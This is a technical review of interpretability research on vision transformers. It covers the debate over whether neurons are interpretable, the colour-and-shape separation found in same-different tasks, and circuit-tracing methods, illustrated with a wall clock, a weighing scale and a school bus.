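Cammarata blames much of the original confusion on InceptionV1's architecture, which made its late layers learn badly, and on weak tools for looking at neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

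高 reports another experiment on curve detectors, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. One of the 10 neurons responded to curves and loops, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to round shapes. Superposition would seem to predict that unrelated features would share a neuron instead.

This is good evidence that a network short of space can merge similar things. But it is arguably a mild test of superposition, because the theory predicts packing mainly among things that rarely appear together, and curves and circles are common in photographs. Rare objects in a late layer would be a harder test, and the results across different network sizes are more relevant to those.

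Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and comes to respond to related ones. In a language model, a neuron for "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible description of a neuron is weak evidence unless it also predicts what the neuron does on new inputs.

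### The replies, and the evidence from language models

Other researchers were less convinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches "readable" too far. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

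The most rigorous follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), tests whether short descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter language model predict what activates them. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one main function, but some had several. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the language model's expert blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

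Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The cat-and-car neuron might likewise look less odd if one examined what it passes to later layers.

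Legible neurons can still form circuits too large to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed to keep their loss within the same 2.9%. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A ViT-B/16 is much smaller, with 36,864 hidden neurons, but each has a separate activation at each of 197 tokens, or more than seven million activations per image.

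These measurements come from InceptionV1 and language models, not vision transformers. InceptionV1 processes images but has no attention or patch grid, and its neurons apply the same filter at many closely spaced positions. The language models are transformers with MLP blocks like those of a ViT, but they process words. Each case makes it more plausible that ViTs have neurons people can interpret, but doesn't show that they do.

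### Which neurons did people rate in ViTs?

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, both experts and students rated ViT neurons harder to interpret than SAE features in every layer. This seems to contradict Cammarata, but the two sides seem to use "neuron" for different things. Tigges and colleagues mean the hidden units of an MLP block, after the nonlinear function. The rating study's SAEs decompose the residual stream, so its "raw neurons" are apparently the stream's 768 entries. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled a third set of units, the 768 outputs of each MLP block rather than its 3,072 hidden units.

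As Mohan and colleagues explain, one can rotate the residual stream without changing what the network computes, provided the weights change to match. Each entry is then a mixture of the old ones, so there is little reason to expect a single entry to mean something by itself. A similar rotation of the hidden units, however, would change the computation, because the GELU function acts on each unit separately.

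The survey is therefore strong evidence for preferring SAE features to entries of the residual stream, but only weak evidence about hidden units. It also relied on the examples that activate a unit most, whereas Cammarata looks at both ends of the activation range. A fair test would have people rate the hidden units of a ViT blind, with examples from both ends, then check whether their descriptions predict activity on new photographs. Until someone does this, SAE features are the better-tested parts for ViT circuits. Circuits of features were also more faithful than circuits of neurons in the same study.

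### Granular Concept Circuits

Some methods for vision models build circuits from neurons. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from a single image and look for several small circuits, each tied to one concept in it. Their method works through the network step by step, measuring for each possible connection between two neurons how much the later neuron depends on the earlier one and whether the two respond to related content. For a photograph of a bus, it might return one circuit for wheels and another for yellow panels, whereas a single class circuit would include both.

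The check for related content helps keep a circuit about one thing, but it may also remove some of the connections that matter most for recognising whole objects. For example, neurons for yellow and for a box-like outline may both feed a bus neuron, although most yellow things are not buses. Whether the labels are right also depends on how the dispute about neurons is resolved. If a circuit passed through the cat-and-car neuron, the measured dependence could be correct while the label "cat" was wrong.

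## Two coloured shapes: colour and form held apart, then compared

Researchers can avoid some of the dispute about what neurons mean by varying the colour and shape of simple objects independently. They can then look for directions in the network that follow each property, whichever neurons those directions involve. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) did this with ViTs that had to decide whether two objects were the same in both colour and shape. They found that some ViTs first combine information within each object to represent its colour and shape in separate directions, and then compare the two objects.

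Bees and ducklings can tell same from different, but it has been surprisingly hard to train neural networks to do so. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes earlier networks that did well on images similar to their training data and much worse on a substantially different set. We therefore can't tell from high accuracy alone whether a model has learned the relation or something about the particular images, which is why Lepori and colleagues examined what happens inside the model.

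### Two tasks with 256 objects

Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, which gives 256 combinations. Pixel values varied at random around each colour, so a model could not solve the task by comparing single pixels. The objects sat on a white background, and for ViTs with 16-pixel patches, each lay inside a square of four patches.

In the first task, an image contains two objects, and the correct answer is "same" only if both colour and shape match. The second task, called relational match-to-sample, has two pairs of objects. A model must judge whether the objects in each pair are the same or different, then answer "same" if the two judgements agree. Two red stars match two blue crosses because the objects within each pair are identical. Children can't do this task until they are about four.

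Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained ViTs on each task by continuing their training on 6,400 labelled images. They also trained a sixth ViT from random weights. They then tested the models trained on the two-object task, without further training, on 1,024 realistic renderings of objects on a table. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on all three tests.

| Earlier training | Images in earlier training | Two objects | Two pairs | Realistic objects |
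|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| Supervised | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Only CLIP could transfer the task to realistic objects, although DINOv2 did just as well on the simple shapes.

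### Where attention moves to the other object

To find the stages, the team measured the share of attention from each object's patches that goes to patches outside that object, ignoring the CLS token. A head's score for an image is the larger of the two objects' shares, and its final score is the average over 1,000 images. If the two shares are 10% and 20%, the head scores 0.2 on that image and counts as fairly local. A score near 1 means the head attends almost entirely outside the object.

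Local heads dominate the first half of the fine-tuned CLIP model. Attention within objects peaks at layer 3 (of twelve, counted from 0). Attention to the other object in the pair rises through the early layers and peaks at layer 6 in the two-object task and layer 5 in the two-pair task. In the two-pair task, attention between the pairs peaks next, as one would expect if the model classifies each pair before comparing the results.

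One attention head in layer 1 compares patches from left to right within each object. By layer 5, another head connects all four patches of an object to one another, and a head in layer 6 connects the two objects. Lepori and colleagues call the earlier processing the perceptual stage and the later processing the relational stage.

DINOv2 has the same two stages, slightly less clearly separated, and the supervised ViT has them loosely. DINO and MAE mix local and global attention throughout. MAE still scored 98.0% on two objects and 93.4% on two pairs, so a ViT evidently doesn't need a clear division into stages to do well on these images. The division isn't sufficient either, because DINOv2's attention also had two stages on the realistic objects, where its answers were no better than guesses.

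After layer 6, nearly all the attention from CLIP's object patches goes to the background. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model stores information in some of these empty patches. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this more plausible with an intervention on a different task. Swapping the left and right strips of an image's tokens, including the background, changed which coloured square the model named. The study concludes that background tokens carry some of the information about order.

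### Swapping only the colour

Attention maps show which patches exchange information but not what they exchange. To find out, the team tried to change an object's colour inside the network while leaving its shape alone, and the other way round. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that replaces only some directions of a token's vector:

h_new = Qᵀ[(1 − m) · Qh_base + m · Qh_source]

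Here h_base is the token to edit and h_source is a token from another image. Q rotates the vectors so that, if the method works, some entries depend on colour and others on shape. The mask m is 1 for the entries to copy and 0 for the rest, and Qᵀ rotates the result back.

Suppose the rotated token for an orange cross is (0, 3, 6, 4) and the token for a brown star is (5, 1, 2, 7). If the first two entries carry colour and the last two carry shape, copying the star's first two entries into the cross's token gives (5, 1, 6, 4), which the later layers should treat as a brown cross. If the other object in the image is also a brown cross, the answer should change from "different" to "same". Copying the star's whole token would leave the answer at "different", because the shapes would no longer match.

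The team learned Q and m separately for each layer and property, keeping the ViT's weights fixed. In the two-object task, the source image always had the same correct answer as the original, so copying a stored answer of "same" or "different" could not produce the required change. During training, the team also shuffled the source object's four patches, so the swap could succeed only if all four carried information about the whole object.

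Both swaps worked in CLIP's early layers, on both tasks. From layer 5 onwards, they performed at or below chance. DINOv2 gave similar results, and the effect was weaker in the other models. As a control, the team copied from the wrong object in the source image, and this never changed the answers more often than chance.

This is causal evidence that the early layers keep colour and shape in separate directions and that the answer depends on both. Colour may still be present at layer 5. By then the two objects' tokens have begun to attend to each other, so the model may have already used the colour or copied it elsewhere, in which case editing the original tokens is too late to change the answer.

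The correct answer is "same" only if both the colours and the shapes match (a logical AND). Lepori and colleagues located two stages of processing, but not a circuit, because they did not identify which heads and MLP units compare the colours, compare the shapes or join the two results.

### Can a swap create its own result?

The search for Q and m selects whatever changes the model's answer, so it might find a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues found that several common interventions, including this one, produce activations unlike the network's normal ones (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). Some of these differences are harmless, for instance when they do not affect later layers. Others can activate a pathway that natural images do not, and the model may then give the predicted answer for the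 wrong reason.

In the two-object experiment, all 256 combinations are possible objects, so an edited brown cross has a natural counterpart. But other tokens may already contain information about the original orange cross, which would leave the network in a mixed state that no image would produce. Comparing the edited tokens with those from an actual picture of a brown cross would show how much they differ.

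Grant and colleagues also discuss a proof that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear mapping can match a network to any proposed algorithm. The proof is a weaker objection here because a rotation is much more restricted.

### What the comparison can use

If the later layers compare colours in general, they should also work with colours that the model has never represented. To test this, Lepori and colleagues took two objects that differed only in colour, wrote the same new vector into both colour entries, and checked whether the answer became "same". They ran the reverse test with two different vectors.

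The comparison worked best on vectors made by adding the entries of two real objects, and next best on averages of two real objects. It had limited success on vectors sampled entry by entry from the normal range, and none on purely random ones. So it extends beyond memorised objects, but not to arbitrary vectors.

The two-pair task also requires the model to represent "same" and "different" as intermediate results. A linear classifier could recover these judgements from the tokens of each pair, with accuracy that peaked around layer 5 and stayed high afterwards. Adding the classifier's "different" direction to a pair of identical objects reliably changed CLIP's final answer at layer 5, but the effect dropped sharply in deeper layers, even though the judgement was still recoverable there. The edit also worked well in DINOv2, but much less well in the supervised, DINO and MAE models.

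### Unseen combinations

Storing colour and shape separately should help a model handle new combinations, because a model that has learned "red" and "star" from other objects can represent a red star without having seen one. Lepori and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on only 32 of the 256 combinations, two colours per shape. On two-pair images with unseen combinations, CLIP reached 98.3% and DINOv2 94.7%, while the other pretrained models reached 84 to 85%.

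Models with more successful swaps were also more accurate, but this is weak evidence that separation causes generalisation. The study compared only six kinds of model, and the two best had trained on far more images. The team also used some of the unseen combinations to train the swaps, which they acknowledge makes the correlation less surprising.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect the link. They ask what an image's vector must look like if linear classifiers trained on a few combinations are to work on all of them, and to give the same predictions whichever permitted combinations they were trained on. For properties with two values each, they prove that the vector must be a sum,

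z = u_colour + u_shape

and that a change of colour must be at right angles to a change of shape:

(u_red − u_blue) · (u_star − u_cross) = 0

If this held for all 256 objects, 16 colour vectors and 16 shape vectors would be enough to describe them.

Pretrained CLIP, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and DINO models only partly fit this description. Sums of this kind explained about 40 to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42% for random baselines. Models that fit better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. None had been fine-tuned on a same-different task, so some separation exists before such training.

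### Failures at either stage

The ViT trained from random weights on 32 combinations reached only 76.5% accuracy on two objects. Lepori and colleagues then tested two additional training signals separately. The first trained layer 3 to keep shape in one half of each token's vector and colour in the other, and raised accuracy to 94.6%. The second rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between objects in layers 6 and 7, and raised accuracy to 93.9%.

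Neither signal alone was enough for two pairs. With the separation signal, accuracy was 54.4%. The attention signal was extended to reward attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9, which raised accuracy to 66.1% on the training images but left it at 50.1% on new ones. With both signals, the model reached 94.1% on new images, but only 77.4% on unseen combinations. So a model can fail because it represents the objects badly or because it doesn't compare them properly, and fixing one problem may not be enough.

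Accuracy fell to chance when the attention signal no longer included a reward for comparing the two objects in a pair, even though the other signals remained. It was still 87.7% without the reward for attention within objects.

### Colour and shape in vision-language models

Later work has found a similar separation in vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma without fine-tuning them. They found a direction for each colour by averaging image tokens from simple drawings of that colour and subtracting the overall average. They then replaced one colour direction with another in photographs:

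h_new = h − (h · v_red)v_red + (h · v_red)v_blue

After this edit, a model may describe a red rose as blue. Across 300 edits per model, the models named the new colour 84.7 to 95.7% of the time. Edits using directions from ordinary linear classifiers worked only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, although those classifiers had learned to detect the colours.

Storing colour and shape separately also has a drawback, because the model must keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Savietto and colleagues found that a model asked whether an image contained a purple heart could wrongly answer yes if the image contained a purple star and a blue heart. When the target was present, accuracy fell as the most similar other object became more similar to it, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97.

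The later, relational stage also has a parallel in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two sample images with a shared pattern, such as small-large-small, and two possible matches. One match repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the sample objects but broke the pattern. The 9-billion-parameter model's early layers represented the samples as more similar to the image with the same objects. From about 30% of the way through the model, the samples were represented as more similar to the image with the same pattern. The smallest Qwen3.5 model never made this change.

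Switching off three attention heads in a Gemma model reduced how often it chose the pattern match from 100% to 50%, which is chance. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it still chose the pattern match every time, so it must be able to reach the answer without those heads. The test used only 60 judgements per condition, and the heads were in the language model rather than the image encoder. The result therefore supports the general idea that models process objects first and relations later, but it doesn't replicate the finding for ViTs.

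### From four patches to real objects

Lepori and colleagues aligned their objects with the patch grid to make the swaps possible, so each object covered only four neighbouring patches, whereas a bus may cover a hundred. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that pretrained ViTs carry a signal for whether two patches belong to the same object. But Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that this signal fades with distance and is weaker on large objects.

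Colour and shape are also rarely independent in photographs. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that linear classifiers can recover an object's usual colour from a greyscale image, because the network's representation of the object's identity also indicates that colour. A "yellow" signal in a greyscale photograph of a school bus might therefore come from the bus's shape.

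## A wall clock: numerals, tick marks and a round outline

A wall clock offers more kinds of evidence than the coloured shapes of the same-different task, including numerals and the tick marks between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which also contains the feature survey, traces how CLIP recognises one photograph of a wall clock and one of a mobile telephone. These are the features it names, with layers counted from 0:

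| Layer | Wall clock | Mobile telephone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Background | – |
| 3 | – | Uniform blue |
| 6 | Numbers | Keypad |
| 7 | Tick marks | Device with buttons |
| 8 | Round clock | Device that displays the time |
| 9–10 | Clock | Communication device |

The number feature responds to printed numerals, which is different from counting things. The clock's circuit has no named colour component. In the telephone's circuit, blue comes first, although most telephones aren't blue. The blue feature may help mark out the surface of this telephone while providing little information about what the object is.

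A wider comparison in the same study makes this plausible. The team built circuits with 100 features per layer and measured how much the circuits for pairs of images overlapped. In later layers, the overlap increased for images of the same class and stayed low for images of different classes. A photograph of a grey telephone would therefore probably share the "communication device" features but not the feature for blue.

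Some earlier features appear in the circuits for several objects. CLIP's circuit for an oscilloscope shares one background feature with the clock's circuit and the "device with buttons" feature with the telephone's. It also includes features for the oscilloscope's display, its body and a red wire.

Numerals and a round shape aren't enough to identify a clock. In the supervised ViT's circuit for a rounded switch with Roman numerals, numeral features from layers 5 and 6 combine with a round-shape feature, and the model classifies the image as "switch". Something else must distinguish a clock from a switch, perhaps the tick marks or the hands, but the diagrams don't show what it is.

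### A weighing scale with all four kinds of evidence

Of the fourteen class circuits the study illustrates, only one has named features for colour, printed text, numbers and overall form. This circuit is from DINOv2 and is illustrated with a photograph of a weighing scale. One strand, in layers 1 to 3, responds to the scale's plain white colour, and another, in layers 1 to 5, responds to the printing on the scale. Layer 6 has separate features for the text of the logo and the numbers on the dial. Layers 8 to 10 have features for the scale's structure, and layer 10 also has a feature for both the text and the numbers.

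This is the closest published match to the invented racing car. But the features for shape and for printing are still separate in layer 10, the last layer in the diagram, so at least part of the combining must happen later. The two kinds of feature could each add to the class score separately, or a later unit could require both, and the diagram doesn't show which.

### How an edge gets its number

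The residual replacement model represents the residual stream at each layer as SAE features plus an error node. Edges connect features in neighbouring layers. An edge from layer 6 to layer 7 combines the effects of the attention heads and the MLP block between them, without showing how much each contributed.

The importance of an edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

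Here m is the score of the target class minus the mean score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. The first factor is how fast m rises with d, the second is how fast d rises with u, and the third is how far u is from its median. Suppose m for the clock class rises by 2 for each unit of "round clock", and "round clock" rises by 0.5 for each unit of "tick marks". If the activation of "tick marks" is 3 and its median is 0, the importance of the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

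The method builds the circuit backwards from the class score. It first selects the k most important features in the last layer. Then, in each earlier layer back to the first, it selects the k features whose edges to those already chosen have the largest total. The main examples use k = 3. Earlier methods ranked a feature by its effect on the whole next layer, so they could select a feature for its effects on features outside the circuit.

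### Gradient correction and its blind spots

Both gradients in the formula are unreliable in a ViT. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces the problem to operations that multiply or divide quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if f = x · x, the gradient is 2x, and multiplying it by the input gives 2x², twice the actual output. For layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each block, gradient times input is close to zero even though the output isn't, because doubling the input hardly changes the output.

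LibraGrad leaves the network's computation unchanged but calculates gradients as if the attention weights, the gate inside GELU and the divisor in layer normalisation were constants. The contributions of the inputs and of the network's constant terms then add up to the output. Mehri and colleagues tested this on ViT-B by deleting the parts of an image that a method ranked as most important and measuring how much the prediction worsened. LibraGrad raised one gradient method's score from 44.2 to 63.1, compared with 26.5 for a random ranking.

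Because the correction holds the attention weights constant, an edge in a circuit can reflect what a head copied but not why the head attended there. For example, if the clock's round outline helped direct a head's attention to the numerals, the edges would not reflect that influence, because it passes through the attention weights.

Like the gradient estimates for the racing-car unit, the edges may not distinguish an AND from a sum. The bias term in LibraGrad's decomposition reflects interactions between features, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* leaves it out of the main analysis.

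### A chain or parallel strands?

The wall clock's circuit detects numbers first, then tick marks, then a round clock, whereas the scale's circuit has parallel strands. The order of the layers doesn't show that each step depends on the one before. CLIP may use the numerals to detect the tick marks, or it may detect the two separately and finish the tick marks one layer later.

The method itself makes chains more likely to appear. The residual stream can carry numeral information from layer 6 straight to layer 8, but the graph has no edges that skip a layer, so it must show this information passing through a layer 7 feature or the error node. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a related problem with transcoders trained on one layer at a time. They tend to learn the same feature again at each layer, which splits one computation into several nodes. Cross-layer transcoders reduce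 this repetition.

Comparing the directions of two connected features can help show whether the edge between them reflects a new computation or an old feature persisting. The team made this comparison for the supervised ViT's Granny Smith apple circuit. Green features dominate layers 0 to 5, features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruits by layer 8, and a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. For most pairs of layers, the strongest edges connected the features with the most similar directions, which suggests that much of the diagram shows features being carried forward.

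There were three exceptions. Between layers 3 and 4, two features contributed about equally to a third. Their cosine similarities to it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) were 0.44 and 0.48, and the similarity of their sum was 0.62, so each seems to supply a different part of the new feature. The error node appeared to play a large part between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9. The second case matters more here because the model is supposed to combine green and round into "Granny Smith" at layer 9, and that step seems to depend partly on information that nobody has named.

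Other researchers prefer transcoders for this kind of question. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that SAEs "do not cleanly expose causal relations between features". In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) add that links between SAE features usually hold for a particular input or batch, which makes it hard to tell whether the model behaves the same way on other inputs.

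Ding and colleagues used transcoders to trace how CLIP and DINOv2 connect icons to abstract words, such as a burning face to "angry". In CLIP, colour and simple shape features had most of the influence at every depth, though the share from objects and other higher-level features grew gradually in deeper layers. Some paths consisted almost entirely of colour and shape features, while others ran mainly through object features. This suggests parallel routes rather than a single sequence from colour to part to object, at least for icons, which are much simpler than photographs.

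Switching off "numbers" in layer 6 could show whether it affects "round clock" through "tick marks". If "round clock" fell but "tick marks" stayed the same, "numbers" would have to affect "round clock" by another route. If both fell, the experimenter could restore "tick marks" to its original value while keeping "numbers" off. Suppose "round clock" fell from 4 to 1 and then recovered to 3. Two of the three lost units would then depend on "tick marks", and the remaining one would suggest a separate route.

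### Scores on 1,500 photographs

The team tested the method on 1,500 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The "neurons" are apparently entries of the residual stream, as in the survey's ratings.

| Measure and circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
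| 1 − completeness, features | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1 − completeness, random features | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Causality, features | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

Feature circuits were far more faithful than neuron circuits in all three models. In CLIP, most of the improvement came from the gradient correction. Selecting features by their edges raised faithfulness only from 50.7% to 52.2%, but correcting the gradients raised it to 82.3%.

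These percentages are averages over circuits of many sizes, from no features through 0.1%, 1% and 10% up to all of them, so they don't apply to the small circuits in the diagrams. A circuit that contains every feature is faithful no matter how the features were chosen, which probably explains part of the random circuits' score. The wall clock's circuit has one or two named features per layer, so its faithfulness could be much lower than 82.3%.

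The completeness test is also weak in DINOv2 and CLIP, where random circuits score even higher than in the supervised ViT. Before the two improvements to the method, CLIP's neuron circuits scored 97.1% on 1 − completeness, but their faithfulness was only 29.2%, compared with 25.0% for random neurons. So a circuit can pass the completeness test almost perfectly without containing much of what the model needs to produce the answer.

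*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) deals with this in language models by subtracting the damage caused by removing a random set of the same size and composition. A similar subtraction for CLIP leaves a margin of 15.3 points on 1 − completeness and 55.3 points on faithfulness. The faithfulness result is therefore much stronger evidence that the method finds relevant features.

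Li and Subramani also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second circuit-finding method. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific, but they varied a lot from one example to the next. The equivalent test here would be to remove the telephone's circuit and see whether CLIP still recognises the clock. The ViT scores are based only on comparisons with random features, so they don't show whether a circuit is specific to its object.

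Ding and colleagues provide some evidence from CLIP, where they added noise to the transcoder features on the most important paths. When these features carried half of the total influence on the answer, strong noise cut the probability of the correct label to about a seventh. The same noise on a matched random set of features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. However, this circuit of features couldn't reproduce the answer without about 3 to 4% of the most active features outside it.

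The causality scores, which concern the links inside a circuit, were close to 54% in all three models. In CLIP, an older method designed for convolutional networks scored slightly higher, at 55.1%, but its faithfulness was only 36.7%. Features can therefore influence one another strongly without explaining the class score. The causality score is an average over many layers and features, so it can't confirm a particular edge, such as the one from numerals to tick marks.

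### Where are the numerals?

The replacement model averages each feature over all tokens:

u = (1/T) Σ_t u_t

where T is the number of tokens and u_t is the feature's activation at token t. A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, which gives 197² = 38,809 pairs of tokens for every pair of features. Adding up their effects before calculating the gradients makes the method about 200 times faster, and a circuit takes only a few seconds per image.

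But the average discards location. Suppose each of a clock's twelve numerals activates the number feature by 1 at a single patch. The average is 12/197, or about 0.06, whether the numerals form a ring, a row or a heap below the clock. The published figure marks the patches where each feature is most active, so a reader can see where the number feature responds, but the edges don't show where effects occur. An effect of the "3" on the nearby rim is added to the same total as its effect on the wallpaper.

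The circuit therefore can't show whether the round-clock feature needs the numerals inside the outline or in the right order. The model itself may well have this information, since some of its features respond to position. One could test this by moving only the numerals outside the rim and measuring the round-clock feature and the class score.

Averaging also hides when the numerals' information reaches the CLS token, because that token is averaged with the patches. The team leaves the CLS token's interactions with other tokens to future work. Ding and colleagues' transcoder circuits also average over patches, so they don't solve the problem.

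### Removing graffiti from a freight car

The most practical test of the method was to ablate features that help the model for the wrong reason. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars show graffiti, and the supervised ViT's circuit for one of them contained features for graffiti, a container and wheels. Marks and colleagues had already improved a language-model classifier by ablating features that people judged irrelevant to the task. The ViT team did the same for seven classes with known problems of this kind, building a circuit from a single image of each class and ablating one misleading feature picked by hand. These features included graffiti for freight cars, bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas and the label on a hard disc.

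They then measured how well the class score separated images of the real object from images with only the misleading feature. For freight cars, for example, the measure is the chance that a randomly chosen image of a freight car gets a higher freight-car score than a randomly chosen image of graffiti alone. Averaged over the seven classes, it rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, a method from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) that searches each class's training images for such features, reached 0.917. One feature from one photograph per class achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

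Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but seven classes make up just 0.7% of ImageNet's validation images, so even a complete failure on all seven would have lowered the total by only 0.7 points. Accuracy on each of the seven classes would be stronger evidence.

The result is still good evidence that the chosen features affect the model's answers on images other than the one that produced the circuit. It isn't evidence for the edges between those features, because the team ablated single features and measured only the class score. Ablation could also show how much CLIP relies on numerals to recognise clocks. Ablating the number feature should lower the clock score for dials with numerals and have little effect on dials without them.

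## A school bus: from colours and grids to wheels, windows and the whole vehicle

Two studies from 2026 trace how CLIP recognises a school bus, using different methods from the wall clock's. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, present ViSAE, a toolbox that finds the connections between SAE features by switching features off. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use cross-layer transcoders. These are the main labels in the two circuits:

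| Depth | ViSAE | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Yellow, green, white, grey, red, grid, round, background | Blue, grid |
| Middle | Sign, vehicle, lights, trees | Wheels, windows |
| Late | Stop sign, bus, flashing lights, school | Working vehicle, school bus |

Both circuits begin with colours and a grid pattern and end with a vehicle. Chen, Li and Peng worked on both studies, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. The circuits also differ in the middle, where one has wheels and windows and the other already has a vehicle, along with trees that are presumably part of the scene.

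"Blue" is a surprising label for a school bus, which is nearly always yellow. The feature may respond to the sky or to reflections in the windows, but we can't tell from the label alone. "Grid" may likewise come from the rows of windows or from something else in the picture.

Neither circuit has a labelled feature for numbers, although many school buses display a number. DINOv2's weighing scale is therefore the only published example with named features for colour, text, numbers and shape. Whether the ViSAE circuit includes printed text depends on whether "school" refers to the printed word.

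### Is "school" a printed word or a concept?

ViSAE labels each SAE feature automatically. It places the feature in the space that CLIP uses to compare images with text, then picks the closest entry in a vocabulary of concepts. The label "school" therefore means that the feature lies closer to this word in CLIP's space than to any other entry.

The label "school" could fit two different features, one for the printed word and one for school scenes. CLIP can recognise printed words, so photographs of the word "SCHOOL" may be close to the vocabulary entry "school", and so may photographs of classrooms and playgrounds. Labels can also fit loosely. Another label in the same layer is "flashing lights", but a still photograph can't show flashing, so the label must partly reflect what CLIP associates with such lights.

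The concept seems more likely. The vocabulary covers colours, textures, objects, actions and similar things, with no separate group for printed words, and the feature appears in the last layer next to "bus" and "stop sign". But the feature could still be responding to the lettering on the bus.

Three photographs could help show whether the feature responds to the printed word "SCHOOL" or to the concept of a school: the bus with its lettering painted over, a blank wall with "SCHOOL" printed on it, and a playground with no writing. A feature for the printed word should respond only to the wall, while a feature for the concept should respond to the playground and probably to the bus without lettering. These tests wouldn't show whether the model needs the feature to recognise the bus. Żukowska and colleagues did use causal tests on photographs with words pasted onto them, and found circuits behind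 CLIP's errors.

### Switching off one concept at a time

To find connections, ViSAE sets one feature in a layer to zero, converts the edited list of features back into an activation vector and runs the next part of the network. It then measures how far each later feature falls:

influence(s → t) = (activation of t) − (activation of t when s is set to zero)

If removing "vehicle" lowers the activation of "bus" from 6 to 4.5, the influence of "vehicle" on "bus" is 1.5. This is a real intervention and doesn't depend on gradients, but because it removes only one feature at a time, it can miss an OR, where either of two features is enough to activate "bus".

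The baseline run should use the activation vector as rebuilt by the SAE, with no features removed. An SAE never rebuilds the vector perfectly, so a comparison with the original vector would count the SAE's error as part of the feature's influence.

### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Chen and colleagues adapted them to ViTs with two equations:

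z_l = φ(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ over l′ ≤ l of W_dec,l′→l z_l′

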